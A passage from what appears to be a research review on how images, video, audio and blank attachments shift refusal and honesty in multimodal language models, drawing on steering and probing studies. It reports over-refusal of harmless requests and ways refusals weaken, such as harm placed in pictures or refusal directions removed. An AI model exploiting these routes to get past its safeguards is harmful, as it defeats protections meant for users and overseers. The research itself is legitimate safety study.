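Zou and colleagues tested five models on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in 13 categories, and counted any response without standard refusal phrases as a successful attack. Illustrations of the harmful content made little difference on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 45.4% of the requests with an illustration, compared with 49.2% of the text versions. But the effect varied widely by category. With illustrations, failures rose from 10% to 25% for illegal activity and fell from 60%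 to 19% for malware.

Images containing written words raised the failure rate much more, by 19 to 25 points in all five models. The rate reached 69.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and ShiftDC reduced it to 39.7%. Written words weakened refusal more than illustrations did, even though they state the harm more explicitly. This supports the view that refusal depends on the form in which harm reaches the backbone, since the words arrive as image vectors instead of text tokens.

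### A refusal direction from text, applied to images

D'Incà and colleagues grouped text requests by whether a model refused or accepted them. They computed a direction as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token before the reply, then steered models along it while asking them to caption safe and unsafe images.

In most layers of the first three models tested, steering produced more refusals of unsafe images than of safe ones, so a direction learned from text carries over to images. But steering also made the models refuse many safe images. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe images. Both safe and unsafe images already had a large component along the refusal direction, and this form of steering amplifies that component.

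The remedy is to remove what all images have in common. D'Incà and colleagues averaged each model's activations on plain images in random colours, then subtracted this average from the activation of every test image. Suppose that, on the scale of the earlier example, plain coloured images average 2.0, a harmless photograph is at 1.9 and a harmful one at 2.8. Subtracting the average puts the harmless photograph at −0.1 and the harmful one at +0.8. Their full method, MARS, pushes an activation toward refusal only if the result is positive, so it does not change the harmless photograph's activation.

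| Model | Unsafe images refused, unmodified | Unsafe images refused with MARS | Safe images refused with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe images and 99.2% of safe ones. In a test with only unsafe images, the 97.1% refusal rate would have looked like a success.

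MARS needs no captions, so the difference it finds between safe and unsafe images must come from the image vectors. Evidently, some information about harm survives the encoder and lies along a direction the backbone learned from text, though its effect is smaller than an offset shared by all images. This is better evidence for the first premise than ShiftDC provides.

The results are uneven, however. On harmful videos paired with innocent questions, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusals from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. It also cut Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of visual reasoning from 50.8% to 38.2%. Describing an unsafe image is not always harmful, so some of the low refusal rates before steering may not have been failures.

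### Why the two results seem to disagree

Zou and colleagues report that images move a model away from refusal, while D'Incà and colleagues report that images already lean toward it. Both can be true because the two teams measured from different starting points. Zou and colleagues compared each image with its own caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the component along the direction from zero. The photograph in the running example fits both descriptions because its position of 2.8 is above zero but 4.2 below its caption's. It is also below the 3.9 midpoint, on the harmless side.

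Before steering, D'Incà and colleagues' models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images and at most 22.9% of the unsafe ones, which supports this reading. If a large component along the refusal direction were enough to make a model refuse, the models would have refused nearly all of these images.

The two directions may also represent different things. Sorting text by content, as Zou and colleagues did, should give a direction closer to harmfulness, while sorting it by the model's response should give one closer to refusal. How much this matters depends on the layer, since *HARC* reports that harmfulness and refusal are separate directions at some layers but share a single axis at others. Zou and colleagues' probes worked best in the middle layers, whereas the strongest refusals in D'Incà and colleagues' first experiment came at layer 31 in Gemma 3 and layer 16 in Qwen3-VL. The choice of direction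 could therefore matter a great deal in one study and very little in another.

The models themselves probably differ too. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to typed requests. This made LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models in Zou and colleagues' analysis, more likely to help with harmful requests, and Qwen3-VL-8B, one of D'Incà and colleagues' models, more likely to refuse harmless ones. The different starting points mean the two teams' findings don't contradict each other, but images still seem to push some models toward refusal and others away from it. Taking both measurements on the same model at the same layer would show how much the starting point and the model each contribute, but neither team did this.

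### Video models that understand the harm and still help

If a model helps with a harmful picture because it has not understood the picture, better vision should solve the problem. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V-DEAL* with six open video models and 5,020 videos. They paired harmful videos with either an openly harmful question or an innocent-sounding one on the same topic, and also asked the questions without the video. An AI judge sorted the responses into refusals, harmful help and safe answers. The table gives averages over the six models.

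| Input | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, no video | 77.0% | 14.2% |
| Innocent question, no video | 41.5% | 12.4% |
| Harmful video, harmful question | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Harmful video, innocent question | 14.2% | 48.3% |

With the same videos, replacing a harmful question with an innocent one cut refusals from 53.1% to 14.2%, and harmful help became more common. The models had usually identified the harmful intent. On a subset of 300 videos, 89.94% of their responses at least partly matched a reference account of it. How well a model described the videos had no consistent relation to how often it gave harmful help. InternVL3.5, for example, was the most accurate on visible details such as weapons and physical contact, but it gave harmful help 49.1% of the time when the question was innocent.

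These results count against the simplest version of the first premise, that recognizing harm is enough to trigger refusal. They don't show that the models strongly represented the harm while giving harmful help, because Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested understanding with separate prompts. A model that can name the harm when asked to describe a video may represent it only weakly when answering an innocent question about the same video.

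To measure refusal inside the models, the researchers computed a refusal direction from text and from images with text, then scored each input by its position along that direction. In all six models, a harmful video with an innocent question scored lower than a harmful question alone. In four of them, it scored higher than the innocent question alone, so the video moved those models somewhat toward refusal.

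One model, InternVL3.5, doesn't fit this account. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues added a harmful video to a harmful question, its average refusal score rose from 3.7 to 30.2, but its refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. Either the score doesn't capture what drives refusal in this model when it processes video, or something later in the process overrides the signal. The output-stage explanation predicts the second possibility. The scores for these videos also varied widely, so the average may describe few of them well.

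The refusal rates without video may be misleading. Qwen2-VL refused 91.3% of the innocent questions and only 83.0% of the harmful ones, probably because the questions were about a video it had not received. If so, the judge counted abstentions as safety refusals. The comparison between the two video conditions avoids this problem because the model always received the video.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues then prompted the models to summarize the visual evidence and weigh it with the question before deciding whether to answer. On half of the videos, paired with innocent questions, the average rate of harmful help fell to 0.8%. This fits the argument, because the prompt turns harm in the picture into harm in words, which the refusal rule handles better. But the prompt also told the models to refuse when the video showed harm, and every video in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything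 would have scored perfectly. InternVideo2.5 nearly did, refusing 99.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL's results are better evidence of judgment, because it refused 36.8% of the time and answered safely in nearly all the remaining cases.

### Attaching a blank image

Most comparisons of typed and pictured requests change both where the harmful content is and whether the input includes an image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of including an image. They kept the whole request in text and attached the same blank image to every prompt, so the image carried no information about any particular request.

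The tests included harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as privacy or self-harm, as well as harmful ones. Each row of the table compares the same model with and without the image attached.

| Model | Sensitive but harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
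| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

The blank image made three commercial models refuse many more harmless requests, but caused no statistically significant change in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3. It made Pixtral much more likely to help with harmful requests. Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran themselves without a separate moderation filter, refused 28 to 32 percentage points more of the sensitive requests across three runs, so a company's filter can't explain that increase. The effect falls mainly on requests that were already borderline, and neutral requests, such as ordinary writing tasks, hardly changed in most models.

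The colour and size of a blank image affected how often models refused sensitive requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more often with a large white image than with a small one. Reasonable caution wouldn't explain these differences, even if people attach images more often to risky requests. Input length doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers padded the text to match the number of tokens in the largest image, Qwen3-VL refused no more than it had without padding. A system message that mentioned an attached file raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals from 14% to 40%, even though no file was attached.

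In terms of signals and rules, a blank image could either strengthen the harm signal for every request or lower the threshold for refusing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues saw only the models' outputs, so they can't tell which. Either way, the first premise is incomplete, because refusal in some models also depends on features of the input unrelated to harm.

The experiment also helps interpret *MMAligner*'s results. A blank image increased harmful help from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points, close to the 41-point fall in refusals that *MMAligner* found in the same model. Much of that fall could therefore come from the presence of an image. The blank image had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet that model's refusal rate fell by 32 points when the harm was in a picture. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures can't be directly subtracted, but Qwen2.5-VL provides better evidence than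 LLaVA that the location of the harm matters. A third condition, with the full typed request and a blank image, would let researchers separate the effect of adding an image from the effect of moving the harm into it in any model.

### Spoken requests

Speech is a useful comparison because a recording can carry exactly the same words as a typed request. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), all the open models tested and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of typed harmful requests, and speech did not substantially lower these rates. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of requests in clean audio, compared with 82.5% in English text. Attempts to get around safety training reduced the models' safety more in text than in speech, partly because the models tended to write longer and more detailed harmful answers to typed prompts.

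*RedVox* (2026) reports the opposite. Models were most vulnerable to spoken requests, giving unsafe or controversial responses to 10% to 44% of them. In open models, adding audio to a typed request also tended to make responses worse, apparently whatever the audio contained, much as adding a blank image does. However, the text-only condition used the typed part of requests that originally came with audio, so the spoken and typed requests may not match in content. *RedVox* also counts controversial responses, many of which were to requests involving stereotypes, and a model can answer those badly without helping anyone do something dangerous.

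*Safety for Whom?* (2026) presented the same queries as text and as synthesized speech to assistants that also receive video from a wearable camera. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed better safety understanding with text. Scores dropped most with speech for VITA-1.5 and Baichuan 1.5, and less for the commercial models. The test covers more than refusal, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a model complied with more harmful requests.

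The argument is consistent with both results. An encoder trained for speech recognition should preserve the words, and training like Ultravox's, which matches responses to speech with responses to text, should carry refusal over to speech. A model with a weaker link between speech and text would lose more of its refusal behavior. But preserving the words can't be enough, because models can read writing in an image and still refuse less than when the same words are typed.

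*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) looked for the part of a speech model that refusal depends on. It intervened on single directions and measured how far the first word of the reply leaned toward refusal. Interventions in the middle and later layers of the backbone had the largest effect, while those in the connector had almost none. Speech models therefore appear to use a refusal mechanism inherited from text, as *MMAligner* found for images. The connector can still matter, because the backbone has to recognize a harmful request from the vectors the connector supplies.

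## What a model needs in order to be honest about what it knows

According to the second premise, honesty depends on what the model knows, not on anything like a harm signal. Text is the best place to test this because there is no image or audio encoder that could cause a bad answer.

### Honest, truthful, calibrated

An honest model says what its own knowledge supports. This is usually also true, but a model can be honest without being truthful, or truthful without being honest. If a model's training text gave the wrong year for a town's war memorial and the model repeats that year, its answer is honest but untrue. Now suppose the model has no date stored, guesses 1921 because many such memorials date from about then, and states it as fact. Even if 1921 is correct, the answer is dishonest because the model has presented a guess as knowledge.

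A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never gives a wrong answer, but it is dishonest whenever it could have given the right one. Researchers therefore can't measure honesty by counting abstentions unless they also know which questions the model could have answered.

Calibration is a property of many answers together. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

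$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. The table shows the calculation for ten invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
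| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The error is 0.14. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, the error would be zero, because six of the ten are right. But its confidence would no longer help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer the same confidence lowers the AUROC in this example from 0.63 to 0.5, the level of guessing. The model that always says "I don't know" has no answers to put in the bins, so neither measure applies to it.

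A model can be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. On factual multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's raw scores gave far too much confidence to its preferred answers. To calibrate the model, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to divide those scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. If two options' raw scores are 4.1 apart, this lowers the model's confidence in the higher-scoring one from 98% to 73%. After the adjustment, the calibration error was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90, so the scores contained good information about which answers were right.

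### The parts of the knowledge state

An honest model would have to notice when it lacks stored knowledge, when the evidence it was given is insufficient, and when it can't reliably perceive its input. For example, a model asked for the date of a memorial may have no date stored, may have been given a passage that describes the memorial without dating it, or may misread 1919 as 1949 in a blurred photograph of the inscription. Models rarely misperceive typed questions, so text studies provide little evidence about the third problem.

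Most of the text research is about stored knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) excludes questions that come with a passage, because a model may get those wrong by misreading the passage or reasoning badly from it, not by misjudging what it has in memory.

Itai and colleagues provide some evidence that models represent these parts separately. Besides harmful requests and invented entities, they studied ambiguous questions, such as one asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. Ambiguity is one way an input can fail to settle the answer. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16, slightly less than the 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm. These two parts of the knowledge state were therefore no closer to each other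 than missing knowledge was to harm.

Steering along the ambiguity direction still changed how often the model abstained on invented entities, but not how often it refused harmful requests. The model's middle layers separated real from invented entities much better than they separated clear from ambiguous questions. The model may have a fairly distinct signal for an unfamiliar name and a weaker one for a question with no single answer, though Itai and colleagues suspect that some of the difference comes from how they built the question pairs.

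### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Stored knowledge about named things is the part researchers understand best. *Do I Know This Entity?* tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then searched the activations at the last token of each name for features that were active for one group and mostly inactive for the other. The features that best separated the groups across all four types were in the middle layers. One feature that marks unknown entities activates on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

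Strengthening this feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing its direction from the weights made the model decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening a known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These features indicate whether the model will be able to recall a fact, and they also affect the recall. When a model retrieves a fact about a name, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the sequence) carry the fact from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names.

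The researchers found the features in the base model, before any assistant training, and the same features control whether the chat model declines to answer. Post-training seems to have attached a new behaviour to an existing signal. Itai and colleagues describe a similar finding from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study. The model in that study declines by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. When they switch it off wrongly, the model invents an answer.

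The same signal has much less influence on what a model says it knows than on whether it answers, so a model can have the signal and still describe its own knowledge badly. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted the answer only a little.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model can recognize a name without having the fact a user wants. It also needs some estimate of whether its answer is right, and a tendency to act on that estimate. Kumaran and colleagues tested for both. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option to decline.

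When the model had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could use the fifth option to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the subject matter, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

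GPT-4o's behaviour fits a softer rule than the sharp threshold in the earlier scheme. For a question of average difficulty, with $C$ as the first-round confidence, the fitted curve is roughly

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - 0.77)/0.20}}$$

The model declines half the time when its confidence is 0.77. On this curve, it would decline about 79% of questions at a confidence of 0.5 and about 34% at 0.9.

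To test cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it as the model answered new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. Between these two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. It therefore got roughly half of the additional questions right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among four options. This means the model could have correctly answered many of the questions it had declined.

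The steering vector, however, captures some readiness to decline as well as confidence, because the researchers ranked examples by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from moving probability between the real answers and the option to decline. But the model chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the decision to answer or decline. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the first round offered no way to decline. It shows only a correlation, but it makes the causal interpretation of the steering experiment more plausible.

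The wording of a model's instructions also affects whether it applies the rule. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to decline when its confidence was below a stated level. With their original prompt, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%. With one of their 20 paraphrases, it declined every question when the level was 100%. A model can evidently have a usable estimate of its own accuracy without acting on it, as the output-stage explanation predicts.

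### What post-training keeps and what it replaces

If different stages of training produce honesty and refusal, later training on images might affect them differently. The best evidence on this from text comes from Du and colleagues, who compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions, Meta's Instruct model and a model that outside developers had fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

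Researchers asked each model whether simple statements were true, then found a direction for truth by subtracting the model's average internal activations on false statements from those on true ones. The base model's direction also worked as a probe on the Instruct model. Its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the Instruct model's own direction on all six datasets, and higher on three of them. On statements about cities, the base model's direction reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own. The two directions were also about equally good at switching the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false".

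Stored facts similarly survived post-training. Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the post-trained model while the post-trained model judged a false statement, and the copied knowledge almost always took effect. Copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

Du and colleagues tested refusal differently. They added each model's refusal direction while the model answered 100 harmless prompts, removed it while the model answered 100 harmful ones, and counted the responses that opened with stock refusal phrases.

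| Model steered | Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused, direction added | Harmful prompts refused, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 59% | 17% |
| SFT | SFT | 100% | 79% |
| SFT | Base | 85% | 99% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | Base | 8% | 95% |

Without steering, the base model refused 21% of the harmful prompts, and the other two models refused at least 98%. None of the three refused more than 1% of the harmless prompts. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse only 8% of harmless prompts, while adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

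The results suggest that a model learns to tell true from false during pre-training and that post-training doesn't change this ability. The Instruct model's way of refusing seems to be added later, so further training might displace it more easily. If so, training on images should be more likely to weaken refusal than honesty.

The SFT model fits the pattern less well. The base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so this kind of post-training had not entirely replaced the old mechanism. Meta did not build its Instruct model from this SFT model, and the difference between the two could come from the data, the training method or both.

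A larger problem is that a truth direction tracks whether a statement is true, not whether the model will admit ignorance. A model could perfectly separate true statements about cities from false ones and still invent a date for a memorial it has never encountered. To be honest about the memorial, it needs an internal signal that it has no stored information about it, and it needs to have learned to respond to that signal by saying it doesn't know. Developers teach this response in post-training, just as they teach refusal.

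In effect, Du and colleagues compared a signal from one disposition with something closer to a rule from the other. A fairer test would follow both signals, or both rules, through the same training. Existing studies cover parts of this test. The unknown-entity signal carries over from the base model to the chat model. The harm signal may be just as durable, since much of it survived fine-tuning that weakened refusal in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. If so, the rules could be more fragile than the signals in both cases. Post-training can also change calibration. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models.

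### Self-knowledge or a cue in the question

A model could decline the right questions without using any information about itself. Suppose it answers 90% of science questions correctly and 20% of history questions. Predicting success on every science question and failure on every history question would be right about 85% of the time, if the two subjects were equally common. This would look like self-knowledge from outside, but anyone with the model's scores by subject could make the same predictions.

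Seo and colleagues argue that much of the published evidence for self-knowledge is of this kind. In one standard dataset, Llama-3-8B's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so the subject alone was a strong clue to whether the model would answer correctly. A yes-or-no format is another clue, since guessing gets half the questions right. A benchmark called SelfAware tests whether models can recognize unanswerable questions, such as whether they like going to the mountains. The correct label for that question is the same for every model, whatever it knows, so the task requires reading comprehension but no self-knowledge.

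Their remedy is to estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract that from its total performance. The remainder should reflect the model's own state. By this measure, existing methods for predicting a model's errors rely heavily on cues in the question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this finding. A predictor trained on the answer histories of several models did better than predictors trained on a single model's answers, and it also worked on models that were not in its training data.

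When models describe their own knowledge, they seem to report how famous something is. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models chose which of two names they recognized better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the panel of models recognized the names, but at about zero with its own record on the names it demonstrably knew. The models almost never preferred an invented name to one they knew, so fame is a good enough cue for telling real names from invented ones, though a poor one for finding the gaps in a particular model's memory.

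### The part that only the model has

A better test is whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models of seven to nine billion parameters in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the models' own activations gave little or no advantage.

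However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, signs that one will succeed also predict success for the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. This advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, as expected if it comes from retrieving facts. They found no advantage in mathematics.

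The 5% advantage may overstate how much information each model's activations contain about its own success. On questions where one model succeeds and the other fails, signs that the other model will succeed lead to the wrong prediction, which lowers the score that the model's own activations have to beat. But this could happen only if the other model's activations contained information about its own success, so some private information must exist. Questions about monuments are factual, and the advantage appeared on factual questions.

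Studies of how well models predict their own behaviour disagree in a similar way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the averaged answers of other models predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Asking what capable AI agents in general would do worked as well as asking about the model itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

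In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) also found that models predict their own behavior better than their peers do. They chose open-ended tasks on which models respond very differently, such as predicting a particular word of their next reply. That choice may explain part of the disagreement. As with Ashuach and colleagues' factual questions, a model's private information is easiest to detect where models differ, because a general idea of how AI systems behave is enough to predict a model that responds like the others.

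### Can models report their inner states?

Other experiments change a model's activations and test whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking Claude models whether they detected an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before their own output could have revealed it.

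*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for counting such reports as introspection. The report must depend on information that isn't available from the input, and it must come from a representation of the model's state, not merely from the state itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold would meet only the first condition.

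Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because only the activations change. To see what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when given an extra option for manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a similar view in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The open models they tested could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

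Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

Other work suggests that ordinary questions can miss an ability a model has. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept raised the probability that a model would report one only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the researchers explained in the prompt how a model might access its earlier states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that doesn't involve injections. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can say that their code is insecure, although nobody trained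 them to describe it.

Honesty about facts requires less than introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense. A model can abstain at the right times if some signal varies with what it has stored and a rule acts on that signal, just as a fuel gauge works because it varies with the fuel in the tank, without any representation of itself. Private information matters more than self-representation, because a cue that any other model could get from the question wouldn't show which facts this model failed to learn. Ashuach and colleagues found that models have such information about facts, but that it adds only a little to what the question reveals.

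### If honesty also depends on recognition

If the sceptics are mostly right, a model abstains because a name looks obscure or because models often fail on the subject. Honesty would then begin, as refusal does, with recognizing something in the input, and the contrast in the fourth step of the argument would be smaller. The known-entity features are some evidence for this, because they respond to the tokens of a name. A photograph of a monument contains no such tokens, so if the image vectors don't activate the right feature, a model could have the date in memory and still behave as if the monument were unknown.

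Describing the picture in words might also restore both dispositions. Naming the monument could activate the familiarity features, much as summarizing the visual evidence reduced harmful help from video models.

Safety refusals and honesty may still have different defaults. A model that misses a sign of harm will help with the request. But if the model declines by default when it sees an unfamiliar name, as the Anthropic study found, missing a sign of familiarity should make it too cautious. Mistaking one monument for another would then be a greater risk to honesty than failing to recognize it.

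## Recalling facts about something seen rather than named

If an encoder changes only the form in which content reaches the backbone, a model that recognizes the Brandenburg Gate in a photograph should recall as much about it as when it reads the name. The second prediction is that it should be just as good at judging whether it can recall the date. Researchers have mostly tested recall, and many models fail. They can name the monument in the photograph and give its date from its typed name, but they give a wrong date from the photograph alone.

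### One question, asked two ways

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of each question. One named the entity, such as Stonehenge, and the other referred only to a picture of it. The entities were everyday objects, dishes and landmarks, and a separate set of questions used handwritten digits in sums. They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families.

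To rule out ordinary reasons for failure, Ashok and colleagues counted a question for a given model only if the model identified the pictured entity and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also dropped any question that the model got right from a meaningless image with no name, because the model could evidently guess the answer. An average of 792 questions remained for each model and dataset.

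The models answered 84.7% of these questions correctly when given the name and a meaningless image, but only 42.1% when given the real picture and no name. The gap was widest for sums, where they scored 98.7% with a typed digit and 31.3% with a pictured one, even though they could read the digits.

Overwritten facts can't explain this difference, because the same weights answered both versions. InstructBLIP had the same problem even though its developers kept its language model frozen. The models still had the facts but often failed to retrieve them when given the picture.

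The filters probably exaggerate the gap. Keeping only questions that a model had already answered correctly with the name favours the named version, and removing lucky guesses made without the name lowers the score for pictures. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) required only that the model could identify the celebrity, landmark, painting or logo in the picture. With only that filter, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly with the name and 27.6% with the picture. The gap was 12 points in a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model and 4 points in Qwen2-VL.

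When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, the models often identified the person but answered with that person's name instead of the relative's.

### Recognition that comes too late

The leading explanation is that the model may recognize what an image shows too late to retrieve facts about it. Each token passes through the backbone's layers once, in order. When a user types "Brandenburg Gate", the early layers can start retrieving facts about it immediately. When the user sends a photograph, the model may not identify the monument until much later, after the layers that retrieve facts have run.

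To find out when identification happens, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of each of two pictures. They then replaced the first picture's activations at a chosen layer with the second's. When they did this at any layer up to the 14th, the model always named the second subject. At around layer 20 of 32, the answer switched to the first subject, so by then the first subject's identity had passed from the image positions to the rest of the sequence. That leaves about a dozen layers for recalling a fact about the subject.

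In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues found evidence that late identification does not fully explain the gap between names and pictures. They froze the image activations at an early layer, so the backbone could not process the picture further, and checked which subjects the model could still name. Two LLaVA variants built on Llama 3.1 could still name many of them. Late identification alone should have made the gap smaller for these subjects, but it was slightly larger, at about 18 points in both variants, compared with 15 and 17 points for subjects that needed more processing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was available early but did not reach the question's tokens in time.

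Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, looked for the layers that pictures bypass. In text-only backbones, recall depended on early layers at the tokens of the name and on later layers at the end of the prompt. Three LLaVA-style models used only the later layers when they answered from a picture, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. For questions that the LLaVA-style models had got wrong and their backbones had got right, the researchers computed the output of the backbone's early feed-forward layers from the typed name and copied it into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the same output to a random position, so the early layers matter.

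Text-only models have the same difficulty with questions such as who the mother of the transistor's inventor was, where they must identify the inventor before recalling the mother. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models often answer such questions correctly if researchers feed a later layer's activations back into an earlier one. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier work shows that the higher layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it. A photograph turns a one-step question into a two-step question, so some of the loss may come from the extra step rather than the encoder. A typed description that avoids the name, such as "the old city gate at the western end of Unter den Linden", would be a fairer comparison than the name itself.

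### Models without the gap

The models in these early experiments are old, and not every model has the problem. Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only backbones, where these existed, using only pictures that each model had identified. Eleven did worse with pictures. The table shows a selection of the results, both for direct answers and for a prompt that asked the model to reason first.

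| Model | Named | Shown | Named, reasoning first | Shown, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
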